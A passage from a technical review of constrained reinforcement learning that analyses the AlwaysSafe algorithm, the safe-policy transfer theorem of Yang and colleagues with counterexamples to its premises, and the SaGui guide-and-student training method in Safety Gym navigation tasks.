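and solves again. Simão and colleagues set α to 0.5 in their experiments. They took the idea from de Nijs, Walraven and colleagues (2017), whose *Bounding the Probability of Resource Constraint Violations in Multi-Agent MDPs* adjusted a bound adaptively to control how often a group of agents overuses a shared resource.

In the example β goes from 1 to 0.875, 0.828 and 0.811, and approaches 0.8. At 0.8, the policy takes a with probability 0.1 when the flag is 0 and never when it is 1. Its highest possible cost is 0.1, its actual cost is 0.09, and its return is 0.19. This already beats the abstract policy, although the agent is still quite unsure of p. If the margin shrinks to 0.01, β rises to 0.978 and the return to 0.199. (In exact arithmetic the loop approaches 0.8 without reaching it, so a program needs a small tolerance or a larger α. With α = 1 the loop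 stops at β = 0.75, with a return of 0.184.)

Sometimes the tightened programme has no solution because no policy can meet the smaller budget. The algorithm then falls back on the abstract policy, which must come from an earlier programme that had a solution. Simão adds a lower limit on β so that the agent can also fall back when the tightened policy would be too cautious to be useful.

### The two safety theorems and their premises

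By Theorem 4.1, the abstract policy's expected cost in the real task is at most d if φ is cost-model-irrelevant, the agent has the corresponding abstract model, and the set of models allowed by the confidence intervals contains the true CMDP.

The main steps of the proof are:

1. At step 1, the z values match the starting distribution over blocks.
2. If they match the robot's movements at one step, they also match at the next, because the abstract policy chooses its actions in proportion to z and the blocks change according to P̄.
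3. The abstract policy's cost in the abstract model is therefore Σ z_t(x, a) c̄(x, a), which the programme keeps at or below d.
4. A cost-model-irrelevant abstraction preserves the cost of such a policy, so its cost in the real task is the same.

None of these steps uses the confidence intervals, so the abstract policy is safe even if the agent is wrong about everything outside the expert's model. The premise about the intervals does ensure that the linear programme has a solution whenever a safe policy exists.

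Theorem 4.4 covers the whole algorithm. With the same kind of abstract model and a chosen failure probability δ, the total violation

Σ_k max(0, cost of the policy in episode k − d)

is zero with probability at least 1 − δ. This applies whether the agent always uses the abstract policy, uses the test, or uses the test with tightening. A detailed policy that passes the test is within budget in every model the intervals allow, and the true model is among these with probability at least 1 − δ. The formula doesn't let a cautious episode make up for an unsafe one.

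The limit still applies to expected cost, so individual runs can exceed it. In the six-state task, a policy whose expected cost equals the limit of 0.1 takes the costly action in one run out of ten.

The safety guarantee depends on knowing the abstract model exactly. Simão and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable because nobody should deploy a learning agent without first understanding what makes it unsafe. Exact knowledge is plausible for a fuel tank, but much less so for a crowded floor. An expert can also leave out a variable. Suppose the model for the delivery robot omits the parcel's weight, and its probabilities come from a month in which one parcel in ten was heavy. For three steps of driving from a cool start, the model predicts an expected cost of 0.1, but on a day when every parcel is heavy, the cost is 1.

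Simão leaves approximate abstract models for later work, but the side-by-side argument used earlier for the simulation bound also gives a limit here. If ε_c and ε_p now limit how far the expert's costs and probabilities are from the true ones, the error in the abstract policy's cost over H steps is at most

H ε_c + C_max × (ε_p/2) × H(H − 1)/2

With 15 steps, a largest cost of 2, exact costs and ε_p = 0.01, the limit is 1.05, so a policy computed for a budget of 2 is only guaranteed to cost at most 3.05.

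Neither theorem covers the reward. Simão and colleagues conjecture that the untested detailed policy keeps OptCMDP's limit on lost reward. The evidence that the tightened version reaches the optimum comes from experiments.

### Experiments

Simão and colleagues tested the algorithm on three small tasks, averaging the results over 100 runs of each. They compared it with OptCMDP and with the untested detailed policy, which uses the abstract model but can exceed the budget.

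The first task, the "simple CMDP", has three states in a ring. Staying put has no cost and no reward. Moving to the next state costs 1 and earns a reward equal to the number of the current state. Each episode has 6 steps and a cost budget of 3. The cost depends only on the action, so the abstraction merges all three states into one. The second task is the six-state example.

The third task is cliff walking on a 4 by 6 grid. The agent must reach a goal at the other end of a cliff, with a reward of −1 per move and −100 for falling. Cells next to the cliff have a cost of 2, cells one row further away have a cost of 1, and the budget is 2. A route along the far edge takes 11 moves and has a cost of 0, while a route one row closer takes 9 moves and has a cost of 4. Choosing between them with equal probability gives an expected cost of 2 and an expected return of −10, the best possible within the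 budget.

| Policy used | Simple | Six-state | Cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Exceeded the budget | Exceeded the budget | Exceeded it for hundreds of episodes |
| Detailed, untested | Safe, optimal | Exceeded the budget | Not run |
| Abstract only | Safe, below optimum | Safe, below optimum | Safe, optimal |
| Tested | Safe, below optimum | Safe, below optimum | Not run |
| Tested, fixed budget of 0.9d | Safe, below optimum | Safe, below optimum | Not run |
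| Tested, with tightening | Safe, optimal | Safe, optimal | Not run |

In the six-state task, the tested version ran the abstract policy in every episode, as the calculation above predicts. The version with a fixed budget of 0.9d switched to the detailed policy after about 500 episodes. Its return can't exceed 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19, because it never uses the last tenth of the budget. Tightening reached the optimum because β moves back towards 1 as the intervals narrow.

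Simão later measured how much reward this caution lost over 10,000 episodes of the six-state task. Using only the abstract policy lost 200.8 in total, or about 0.02 per episode, which is close to the difference between 0.18 and 0.2. The best settings of the tightening method lost 12.5. In the simple task, tightening produced very cautious policies in the first few episodes, and these did worse than the abstract policy. A lower limit on β of about 0.9 worked best there, losing 42.6 over 300 episodes, compared with 210.5 for the abstract policy alone.

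The cliff result favours AlwaysSafe for a reason unrelated to abstraction. The cost depends on both coordinates, so the abstraction has to keep both. It therefore merges no states, and the "abstract" model that the expert supplies is the complete transition model. AlwaysSafe had to learn only the rewards, while OptCMDP also had to learn the transitions. Simão and colleagues attribute the smaller loss of reward to the fact that cost and reward both discourage walking near the cliff. Knowing the transitions in advance must also have helped, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

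The experiments also used narrower confidence intervals than Theorem 4.4 requires. According to Simão, the margin on a transition probability p̂ after n trials was

1/n + √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n )

and didn't depend on δ. The second term is one standard error, the typical size of the estimation error, so with plenty of data the margin is barely wider than that. In the six-state task, the true p would lie above the interval roughly one time in six, and a tightened policy that spends its whole allowance would then slightly exceed the budget. The plots show costs averaged over 100 runs, which could hide such small violations. They confirm that the algorithm is safe on average, but not at the confidence level in the theorem. The experiments also assumed that the agent knew in advance which states could follow each state, to reduce the size of the linear programmes.

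Those programmes list every state, action and step, which limits the method to small tasks. The largest grid in the thesis experiments has 24 cells. A separate test, a chain of 20 positions with a small reward at the start and a large one at the end, required more exploration. The tightening method found the optimal policy there without exceeding the budget, but two versions of ordinary Q-learning didn't find it.

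Simão also ran the taxi task with a budget of 0, meaning the taxi was never allowed to run out of fuel. This budget can't be tightened, because no fraction of 0 is smaller than 0. The abstract policy stayed safe but never became optimal, because it had no information about the passenger's location or destination. The untested detailed policy learned the job but ran out of fuel in some early episodes. It learned to stay safe and reached a high return sooner than the algorithms without the abstract model.

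## The transfer theorem, 2022 to 2023: when a safe policy stays safe

The small model in AlwaysSafe could also be a source task, where an agent learns a safe policy to reuse in the larger target task. In a 2022 workshop paper, *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Simão and colleagues assumed that the source task is a Q^c-irrelevant abstraction of the target task. They claimed that any policy that is safe in the source is then safe in the target. They gave no proof and cited AlwaysSafe, whose theorem assumes the stricter condition of cost-model irrelevance. In 2023, Yang and colleagues stated the claim as a theorem and proved it.

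### The theorem

The 2023 version has three numbered assumptions:

- The source and target tasks have the same actions.
- The source budget is no larger than the target budget, d_source ≤ d_target.
- φ is Q^c-irrelevant. If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), then Q^c_π(s₁, a) = Q^c_π(s₂, a) for every action a and every target policy π.

A lemma says that a source policy has the same cost-return in both tasks:

Q^c_source(φ(s), a) = Q^c_target(s, a) for every target state s and action a

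On the left the policy runs in the source task, and on the right its lifted version runs in the target. The theorem follows in one line, because a policy that is safe in the source satisfies

Q^c_target(s, a) = Q^c_source(φ(s), a) ≤ d_source ≤ d_target

In the 2022 version, the two tasks shared a budget and a cost function. The algorithm computed the target's costs from φ(s), so merged states always had equal immediate costs. The 2023 version drops both restrictions, so φ can merge states that cost-model irrelevance would keep apart. For example, suppose every action in state A has a cost of 0.9 and ends the run. Every action in state B has no cost and leads to state C, where every action has a cost of 1 and ends the run. With γ = 0.9, A and B both have a cost-return of 0.9 under every policy, so φ may merge them, although their immediate costs and next states differ.

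This merge depends on the discount factor. Without discounting, the cost-returns of A and B would be 0.9 and 1. Cost-model irrelevance doesn't involve the discount factor, so a merge that satisfies it is sound for both discounted and undiscounted budgets.

### The proof by induction

The proof compares the target task with a source task. Yang and colleagues build the source task as in the earlier abstract models, by averaging the target's costs and transition probabilities over each block x, with a weight w(s) for each state s.

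The proof uses a process in which the robot takes T steps in the source task and then continues in the target task. Let Q_T(x, a) be the cost-return of this process from abstract state x. Induction on T shows that Q_T(φ(s), a) = Q^c_target(s, a) for every T.

1. With T = 0, the robot is in the target from the beginning, so there is nothing to prove.
2. With T = 1, the cost-return is the average Σ_{s∈x} w(s) Q^c_target(s, a). Q^c-irrelevance makes every term in the block equal, and the weights add up to 1, so the average is that common value.
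3. With more steps, write out the first one as an average over the block:

Σ_{s∈x} w(s) [ c(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) Σ_{a′} π(a′ | φ(s′)) Q_{T−1}(φ(s′), a′) ]

By the induction hypothesis, Q_{T−1}(φ(s′), a′) equals Q^c_target(s′, a′). The bracketed expression is then the target's formula for Q^c_target(s, a). The values being averaged are equal, so their average is the same value.

The printed proof ends there, but the lemma concerns a robot that never leaves the source task, so the proof needs one more argument. With γ = 0.99 and costs between 0 and 1, everything after step T contributes at most 100 × 0.99^T to a cost-return. This bound is about 0.004 at T = 1,000 and shrinks towards zero as T grows. The source and target cost-returns differ by no more than this bound for any T, so they are equal.

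The weights don't affect the result, even when they change the model. If A and B have equal weights, an action in the merged state has a cost of 0.45 and leads to C with probability 0.5, so its cost-return is 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9. If A has a weight of 0.2, the cost is 0.18 and the probability of reaching C is 0.8, so the cost-return is 0.18 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.9.

Abel and colleagues bounded the error in optimal values by switching tasks after T steps. Yang and colleagues borrowed this idea, set the error to zero, and replaced the best action at each step with an average over the actions of a fixed policy. The second change matters most for safety, because a budget applies to the policy the agent actually runs.

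### The source has to match the target

The three numbered assumptions don't guarantee safety on their own. Suppose the target is the warehouse with broken glass in the left aisle, and the laboratory is a copy without the glass. Let φ merge no states, so that it is trivially Q^c-irrelevant, and let both budgets be 0.5. A policy that always goes left has a cost-return of 0 in the laboratory and 0.81 in the warehouse. All three assumptions hold, but the policy is unsafe in the target because it exceeds the budget there.

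The missing premise is that the source task is an average of the target task. The 2022 paper includes it in the main assumption, while the 2023 paper puts it in an appendix on how to obtain the source. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) points out that assuming a Q^c-irrelevant φ on the target does not constrain the source task's dynamics, which could be vastly different from the target's.

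In practice, engineers build the laboratory first instead of computing it from the workplace, so someone has to check that the premise holds. For every laboratory state and action, the cost and the probability of reaching each next state must equal an average over the matching workplace states, for some choice of weights. If φ is cost-model-irrelevant, every choice of weights gives the same model, and the laboratory must match it.

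### Safe from where?

The proof of the theorem requires Q^c_source(φ(s), a) ≤ d_source for every state and action, including actions the policy never takes. This is a stronger condition than keeping the expected cost-return from the start of a run within budget.

Few policies meet this premise. In the toy case with the short and long routes, with a budget of 0.25, even the policy that always takes the long route violates it twice. Q^c(start, short) is 0.49, because it includes the risk of taking one short step before following the policy, and the cost-return from inside the hazard is 1.82.

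The lemma also supports weaker guarantees. Averaging both sides over the policy's own actions gives equal cost-returns from each state, so a policy that is within budget from every source state is within budget from every target state. Zubia and colleagues define their constraint this way. Averaging over the starting states too gives the ordinary meaning of "safe", but only if each block has the same starting probability in both tasks. If the robot is switched on inside the hazard in one out of five workplace runs, the policy that always goes long has an expected cost-return of 0.2 × 1.82 = 0.36 there, compared with 0 in the laboratory.

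(The 2023 appendix contains a slip here. It obtains the chance of starting in a block by averaging the chances of starting in its states, where it should add them. With two merged states that each start half of the runs, the printed formula gives 0.5 instead of 1. The lemma doesn't use this formula.)

The guide in the experiments falls between these definitions. Yang and colleagues say that they train it to keep Q^c(s, a) at or below d for its own actions in the states stored in its experience, and that this basically ensures safety even if the run begins with an unsafe step. But the training rule compares d with an average over those states. If nine in ten of them have a cost-return of 1 and the rest have a cost-return of 30, the average is 3.9, which satisfies a budget of 5, yet the guide would be far over budget whenever it started in one of the high-cost states.

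### Which policies the condition has to cover

As printed, the definition of Q^c-irrelevance applies to every target policy. The 2022 paper likewise requires merged states to have equal values "for all actions and all policies". This includes policies that depend on the input φ removes, so removing even a harmless goal signal can violate this condition, as the following new counterexample shows.

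The robot starts in a corridor, where either action moves it to a fork at no cost. At the fork, turning left has a cost of 1, turning right has no cost, and either turn ends the run. A sensor shows whether the goal is on the left or on the right, and its reading stays the same during a run. The goal affects only the reward. Take the policy that turns towards the goal, with γ = 0.9:

- If the goal is on the left, the cost-return from the start is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
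- If the goal is on the right, it is 0.

The two starting states differ only in the goal reading, so φ merges them. Their cost-returns differ, however, so φ fails the printed condition, even though the hazard does not depend on the goal and φ is cost-model-irrelevant. The cost-returns differ because the policy uses the goal reading to decide whether to incur the cost.

The counterexample depends on the corridor. Q^c fixes the first action, so turning left at the fork has a cost-return of 1 wherever the goal is. Q^c differs between readings only if the reading is still informative one step later and the robot still has a choice that affects the cost. Random noise that the sensor draws afresh at every step would pass the test, because its value at one step gives no information about later steps.

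As printed, the assumption fails even for a goal that stays in place. In Safety Gym, a policy could drive the robot into the nearest hazard when the goal is on the robot's left and keep it still otherwise. This policy's safety depends on the goal's position, so the assumption doesn't hold for the map that discards the goal lidar, which Yang and colleagues use in their experiments. Zubia and colleagues print the same condition, over all policies, and write that it is "easy to show" that discarding the goal lidar satisfies it, but the same policy is a counterexample.

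The theorem survives because its proof never uses the full condition. In step 3, the policy chooses its next action from φ(s′), so it acts the same way in merged states. The proof applies irrelevance only to such lifted policies. The following condition is therefore enough:

If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), then Q^c_{π∘φ}(s₁, a) = Q^c_{π∘φ}(s₂, a) for every action a and every source policy π

Here π∘φ is the lifted version of π. The earlier definition of Q^π-irrelevance has the same restriction, since it requires the policy to treat merged states alike. The restriction removes the problem at the fork, because a lifted policy turns left with the same probability p wherever the goal is, and its cost-return from either starting state is 0.9p. The lemma that Zubia and colleagues use already covers only source policies, so restricting their definition in the same way fixes it.

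Cost-model irrelevance implies the weaker condition, by the earlier induction on the number of steps left, but A and B are a counterexample to the converse. Cost-model irrelevance is easier to verify because one can check costs and transitions without considering any policy, for instance by constructing φ from the cost's ancestors.

The proof also keeps a single policy π fixed, so transferring one policy requires equal cost-returns only under that policy. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) makes a related distinction between irrelevance conditions for evaluating a policy and those for learning the best one. Any further training in the laboratory changes the policy and may invalidate a check made only for that policy, whereas a map that works for every lifted policy needs only one check.

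### Preserving the lowest achievable cost is not enough

Another new counterexample shows that the condition can't be weakened further to require merged states to agree only in the lowest cost-return that any policy can achieve. This weaker condition would be Q\*-irrelevance with costs in place of rewards. A reader could wrongly conclude from the citations that it is enough, because Zubia and colleagues credit their lemma to Abel and colleagues, who proved their results only for optimal values.

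State s₁ always leads to j₁, and s₂ always leads to j₂, both with a cost of 0. At j₁, turning left has a cost of 1 and turning right has a cost of 0. At j₂, both turns have a cost of 0. Every turn ends the run. The lowest achievable cost-return from s₁ or s₂ is 0 for either action, because the robot can always turn right later. So φ may merge s₁ and s₂, but it keeps j₁ and j₂ separate because turning left has a cost of 1 at j₁ and 0 at j₂.

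Suppose the policy turns left at both s₁ and s₂. With equal weights and γ = 0.9, the robot reaches j₁ half of the time in the averaged source task, so the cost-return from the merged state is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which is within a budget of 0.5. In the target task, the cost-return is 0.9 from s₁ and 0 from s₂. If every run in the workplace starts in s₁, the policy exceeds the budget by 0.4.

In this example, the source policy is safe from the start but not from j₁, where its cost-return is 1. The failure doesn't depend on the policy being unsafe from j₁. Suppose the first step costs 0.5 from both s₁ and s₂, and the budget is 1. In the source, the cost-return is then 0.95 from the merged state and at most 1 everywhere else, so the policy is within budget at every state and action. In the target, the cost-return from s₁ is 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, which is above the budget.

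In both examples, the source task gives the correct lowest achievable cost but the wrong cost for a policy that accepts some. A guide usually does accept some cost. Yang and colleagues reward their guide for moving around so that it explores, and a cost budget above zero lets it take a hazardous shortcut.

The table compares the four conditions. The second column refers to the fork.

| Merged states must have | May φ discard the goal reading? | Does the lemma hold? |
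|---|---|---|
| Equal cost-returns under every target policy | No | Yes |
| Equal cost-returns under every lifted policy | Yes | Yes |
| Equal costs and chances of reaching each block | Yes | Yes |
| Equal lowest achievable cost-returns | Yes | No |

### A source that overestimates the cost

The lemma gives an equality, but the theorem needs only one direction of it. If the policy costs no more in the target than in the source, then

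Q^c_target(s, a) ≤ Q^c_source(φ(s), a) ≤ d_source ≤ d_target

and the policy is still safe. A laboratory that is too dangerous is acceptable, and merged states may have different cost-returns as long as the source gives a figure that is high enough for the worst of them.

To verify this without running the policy in the target, one can check a single step at a time. Write V^c_source(x) for the policy's cost-return in the source, averaged over its own actions in x. The following is sufficient for every target state s and action a:

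c(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V^c_source(φ(s′)) ≤ Q^c_source(φ(s), a)

The left side is the cost of one real step plus the source's estimate of the remaining cost. For the proof, let D be the largest amount by which Q^c_target(s, a) exceeds Q^c_source(φ(s), a) over all states and actions. After one step, the remaining excess is at most γD after discounting. So D ≤ γD, which requires D ≤ 0. This derivation is new in this form, but it is the one-sided check from control verification, with the source task's cost-returns as the upper limits for each block.

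The simplest way to meet the condition is to raise costs in the laboratory and leave movement unchanged. If a hazard is an area marked on the floor, entering it has a cost but doesn't affect how the robot moves. Marking a larger area in the laboratory than in the workplace then meets the condition for every policy.

Making the movement riskier is less reliable, because which outcome is worse depends on what the policy does next. In the toy case, raising the chance of sliding into the hazard from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the cost-return of the short route from 0.49 to 0.82. This change is conservative because the hazard has a higher cost-return than the exit under every policy. When the worse outcome differs between policies, as when one handles a narrow passage well and another doesn't, a change that overestimates the first policy's cost-return may underestimate the second's.

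A source budget below the target budget leaves room for the source to underestimate the cost-return. If the underestimate is at most m, the policy is still safe when d_source + m ≤ d_target, and the earlier error bounds give values for m. *SPiDR*, a method for moving policies from simulators to real robots, is also deliberately pessimistic. It randomly varies the simulator's settings and adds the uncertainty about the real world to the safety constraint.

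As in control verification, the price of overestimating is that the laboratory may reject policies that would be safe at work.

### A removed variable that affects safety

The conditions above separate a harmless goal signal from a variable that changes the danger, such as a carried load. Suppose a 10 kg robot travels at 1 m/s and its brakes exert a force of 10 N. It slows by 1 m/s every second and stops within 0.5 m. With a 10 kg load, the same force slows it half as quickly, and it needs 1 m to stop.

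The laboratory robot never carries anything, so its policy has no input for the load. It has learned to brake 0.8 m before a hazard. Without a load it stops 0.3 m short of the hazard and its cost-return is 0, but with the load it runs into the hazard. If it enters at step 12 and stays for 20 steps, its cost-return with γ = 0.99 is about 16, more than three times the budget of 5 that Yang and colleagues use in their simplest layout.

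The target robot has a sensor for the load, and φ discards both its reading and the goal's. The policy receives the same input in both states, but the cost-return is 0 in one and 16 in the other. No choice of weights fixes this. If the laboratory robot carried the load in one run out of ten, its average cost-return from this position would be 1.6, within the budget, but the loaded robot at work would still have a cost-return of 16.

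Whether a variable is harmless can depend on details of the machine. If wheel grip, rather than the brakes, limited the braking, the extra weight would also increase the grip, and the stopping distance would stay about the same. The person who chooses φ has to know which case applies, and can't learn this from data collected in a laboratory without loads.

One remedy is to keep the load in φ, which requires a load sensor in the laboratory and training runs with different loads. Another is to train only with the heaviest load, so that the source overestimates the cost. This usually works for braking but can fail for other manoeuvres, because a policy trained on a heavy robot pushes harder. Suppose the robot chooses an action once a second and starts from rest, 0.4 m from a hazard. A push of 10 N for one second moves the loaded robot 0.25 m but the unloaded robot 0.5 m, into the hazard. Checking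 the one-step inequality would reveal this, since it compares the unloaded robot's next position with the source's estimates.

In one of their layouts, Zubia and colleagues varied a simulated robot's mass and friction. The most challenging combination appeared to be the largest mass with the lowest friction, which gives the longest stopping distance. They treat mass as part of the task's dynamics, not as an input, but the same physical problem can be described either way. If the load varies and the target robot can sense it, φ removes a variable that matters. If every deployed robot carries the same load, the target has different dynamics from the source.

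### Readings that are not full states

The proof also assumes that s is a full state, but the simulated robots choose their actions from incomplete sensor readings. Zubia and colleagues list 44 numbers, excluding those for the goal: 16 lidar numbers each for hazards and vases, and three each for speed, acceleration, rotation and the magnetic field. Touching a wall has a cost in their tasks, but no sensor on the list detects walls.

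As a result, the goal reading can carry information about safety. The goal lies inside the walls, so if the lidar detects it straight ahead, no outer wall stands between it and the robot. If the goal is behind the robot, a wall may be one step ahead. Two readings can therefore have the same hazard and vase values but different expected costs for driving forward. The map merges these readings because it discards the goal, so it isn't Q^c-irrelevant at the level of readings, even for lifted policies.

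The transfer can still be safe, by an argument that again seems to be new. Apply the theorem to the simulator's full state, which includes the positions and speeds of all objects, and not to the readings. Let φ remove the goal's position from this full state. Suppose that:

- the goal affects neither the costs nor the movement of anything else;
- the laboratory matches the target in every other respect;
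- in the same physical situation, the robot gets the same safety readings x_c in both tasks.

Then φ is cost-model-irrelevant on full states. A policy that uses only x_c is still a policy on the reduced full state, though it ignores most of it, so the theorem applies and the policy's cost-return from each physical situation is the same in both tasks. This holds even if the policy can't observe the walls, and it will hit them as often in the target task as it did in the laboratory.

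The match between tasks must also cover the distribution of starting states. If the program that generates layouts keeps hazards away from the goal, adding a goal changes where the hazards tend to be. This can change the policy's expected cost from the start of a run, even though its cost from any given layout stays the same.

Incomplete readings are a bigger problem for the stronger guarantee, that the policy is within budget from every state. Nobody can check this from readings alone, because each reading corresponds to many physical situations. The estimated cost-return of a reading is an average over the situations in which the robot got it, and those depend on which policy was controlling the robot.

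Suppose the guide drives the robot forward whenever its readings show nothing nearby. In the guide's own laboratory runs, one such reading in 50 occurs just before a wall, and hitting the wall adds a cost of 1 at the next step. With γ = 0.9, the estimated cost-return is 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018, far below a budget of 0.25. In deployment, another policy steers the robot towards goals near the edge of the floor and then hands over to the guide. If half of the handovers with this reading occur just before a wall, the guide's average cost-return from them is 0.45, which is above the budget. The guide, walls and readings are unchanged, so the increase comes entirely from the route the robot takes to the handover.

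If the policy observed full states, a guarantee from every state would cover any handover, however the robot got there. Because it observes only readings, the guarantee covers only the mixture of situations in the guide's own experience. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the general problem among their limitations, writing that the source task may not provide useful safety information if the cost function or the "trajectory distribution" changes. A wall sensor would solve the problem in this example, but in other cases the policy may need a memory of recent readings.

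## Training a new policy under a transferred guide, 2023

A guide that passes these checks can't perform the target task, because φ removes the goal readings from its input. Yang and colleagues therefore train a second policy, the student, which receives the full input [x_c, x_r] and learns from the target task's rewards. The guide controls the robot for part of the training, and the student earns extra reward for acting as the guide would. They call the method SaGui, short for "safe guide".

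### Training the guide without a goal

Yang and colleagues train the guide with SAC-Lagrangian, a version of the SAC algorithm for tasks with a cost budget. It estimates both Q^r and Q^c, and adjusts the policy to maximise

Q^r(s, a) − β Q^c(s, a)

plus a bonus for entropy, which measures how random the policy's choices are. The weight β is the safety multiplier. It rises while the estimated cost-return is above the budget d, and falls while it is below. In the toy case with the short and long routes and a budget of 0.25, β would settle near 0.93, the penalty at which both routes are equally attractive.

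The laboratory has no task reward, so the algorithm only makes the policy as random as the safety budget allows. A robot that pushes forwards and backwards at random mostly cancels its own movement, so this guide, called MaxEnt, was safe but explored little of the floor. Yang and colleagues therefore added a reward for the distance between each state and the next, which in the experiments was how far the robot moved in one step. The resulting guide covered a larger area. The reward doesn't distinguish new ground from old, so driving in circles would be rewarded as much as crossing the floor. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that larger steps combined with a random policy explored much better in practice.

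The guide also has to rescue the student, and the displacement reward may make it worse at that. The reward encourages speed, and the budget lets the guide incur some cost to move faster. A policy trained only to minimise cost would rescue the student more cautiously, but it might learn to stand still, which would give the student little useful experience.

### The student's reward

In the target task, the student's reward for each step is

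r(s, a) + β log π_guide(a | φ(s))

Here β is the student's own safety multiplier. Suppose the guide would turn right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.11 and −2.30, so turning left earns the student 2.2β less than turning right. β grows while the student is over budget, which pushes it to follow the guide more closely, and shrinks once the student is under budget, so that the task reward matters more.

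The extra term comes from the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Penalising the divergence between student and guide with weight ω adds

ω log [π_guide(a | φ(s)) / π_student(a | s)]

to the reward. This splits into ω log π_guide, which is the pull, and −ω log π_student, which is another entropy bonus. SAC already handles entropy, so only the pull needs to be added. Yang and colleagues then set ω = β.

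In their 2022 version, Yang and colleagues wrote that the influence of β vanishes as the student becomes safe, so the method still solves the original problem. That is true if the best policy stays below the budget. If the best policy uses the whole budget, as the coin toss between the routes nearly does, β can settle at a positive value, and the student is still pulled toward the guide. Suppose β settles at 0.5, and the guide takes the left one of two corridors that have no safety cost nine times out of ten. The student then earns 1.1 less for going right. If the right corridor leads to the goal sooner but earns only 1 more in task reward, the student will favour the left one.

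### Two ways of sharing control

The pull changes what the student learns, but an untrained student is still dangerous. Yang and colleagues tested two rules for deciding which policy controls the robot during training.

Under linear decay, the guide starts with full control, and its probability of acting falls by a fixed amount after each round of training. Early in training, the program usually chooses between guide and student at every step, but later it usually chooses one for a whole episode.

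Choosing again at every step which policy acts can be unsafe even if both policies are safe. Suppose a hazard lies straight ahead, and the robot needs two steps in the same direction to get around it. The guide always passes on the left and the student always passes on the right, so each avoids the hazard on its own. If a fair coin decides who acts at each step, the two steps go in different directions half the time, and the robot drives into the hazard. The schedule also increases the student's control over time, whether or not the student has become safe.

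Under control switching, the student starts every episode. After the first step with a cost, the guide takes over and keeps control until the episode ends. The student therefore gets more practice as it gets safer, without a schedule.

Both rules produce data from actions the student didn't choose, which can make its value estimates unstable. To limit this, the algorithm weights each step by the probability that the student would take the action, divided by the probability under the policy that took it. If the student would have taken the guide's action with probability 0.2 and the guide took it with probability 0.8, the weight is 0.25. Yang and colleagues keep all weights between 0.1 and 2. With control switching, they also store the two policies' steps separately and draw three quarters of the training samples from the student's steps.

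### What the switching rule guarantees

The transfer theorem covers only the guide, so the combined behaviour of student and guide needs its own argument. The one below is a new derivation. Assume that the guide's cost-return is at most d from every target state, and that a single step costs at most 1. Let T be the step at which the first cost occurs, counting from 0. Everything before T costs nothing. The step itself costs at most 1, and the guide controls everything after it, so the expected discounted cost from step T onwards is at most

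1 + γd

With d = 5 and γ = 0.99, this is 5.95, which exceeds the budget. Even if the guide stays within budget from every state, the combination can exceed it, because the student has already incurred a cost when the guide takes over.

The bound is multiplied by γ^T when measured from the start of the episode, so the excess matters only if the first cost comes early. Training the guide with a budget of (d − 1)/γ removes the excess, since 1 + γ(d − 1)/γ = d.

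| Target budget d | Bound from the switch, 1 + γd | Earliest harmless switch | Guide budget that removes the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.95 | Step 18 | 4.04 |
| 8 | 8.92 | Step 11 | 7.07 |
| 25 | 25.75 | Step 3 | 24.24 |

The theorem's stricter premise, which also limits Q^c(s, a) for actions the guide would never choose, would remove the excess too. Q^c(s, a) is the expected cost of the student's costly step followed by the guide's control, so that cost would be at most d. But the guide's training applies this limit only to the guide's own actions, in states from its stored experience.

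Those states may differ from the ones in which the student hands over control. A student heading for a goal on the far side of a hazard may enter the hazard at full speed, which a trained guide has no reason to do. Suppose each further step inside the hazard costs 1. The cost from the switch onwards stays within a budget of 5 only if the guide gets the robot out within four more steps and avoids hazards afterwards. If the robot needs ten, the discounted cost is about 10.5. Other runs may cost less, so the average could still be acceptable, but the guide's training does not ensure this.

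Because the guide trains in a laboratory, many of its training runs could start inside hazards, at high speed, or wherever half-trained students tend to end up. This might remedy the problem, but Yang and colleagues didn't test it.

Control switching reacts only after a cost has occurred, so even a perfect guide cannot make it satisfy a budget of zero. It suits hazards where one brief contact is tolerable, but it comes too late if the first cost is an injured person.

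### Measuring a safe transfer

Yang and colleagues proposed two measures of how much a transferred policy improves safety. Safety jump-start is how much closer transfer brings the expected cost-return to the budget in the first episodes of the target task, compared with learning from scratch. Δ time to safety is the difference in the number of steps the learners with and without transfer need to come within budget.

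Suppose the budget is 5 and a learner trained from scratch starts with a cost-return of 60. If transfer reduces this to 20, the safety jump-start is 40. If transfer reduces it to 3, the jump-start is 55, because improvement below the budget doesn't count. If the learner trained from scratch needs 400,000 steps to become safe and the transferred one needs 100,000, Δ time to safety is 300,000. It is 400,000 if the transferred learner is safe from the beginning.

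Two similar measures apply to reward. Return jump-start is the improvement in initial return, and Δ time to optimum is the number of steps saved in reaching the best performance. In 2022, Yang and colleagues specified that these measures should only be used to compare methods that never exceed the budget. Otherwise, a method could score well on reward by ignoring safety.

### The Safety Gym experiments

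Yang and colleagues tested SaGui in three navigation layouts. The reward was for progress towards the goal, with a bonus for reaching it.

| Layout | Robot | Hazards and vases | What moves between episodes | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Point | 1 hazard | Neither the goal nor the hazard | 5 |
| Semi-dynamic | Car | 4 hazards, 4 vases | The goal | 8 |
| Dynamic | Point | 8 hazards, 1 vase | The goal, hazards and vase | 25 |

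The experiments compared SaGui with five other methods. Two were SAC-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which changes the policy in small steps that satisfy the constraint. Both learned from scratch. Another two were the same algorithms trained first on the displacement reward and then on the target reward. The fifth was Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO), by Peng and colleagues, in which an expert policy supervises a learner.

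Several of these comparisons gave the other methods an advantage. The pre-trained versions already had the goal lidar during their first stage, so their input didn't change. EGPO's expert had been trained on the target task, and Yang and colleagues included it as an upper bound. They also changed when the expert intervenes. In EGPO it usually does so when the learner's actions differ too much from its own, but in their version it takes over after an unsafe action and keeps control until the end of the episode, much as the guide does in SaGui.

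Each experiment used ten random seeds. The table summarises Yang and colleagues' reported results for training and for the learned policy acting alone.

| Method | Cost during training | Learned policy on its own |
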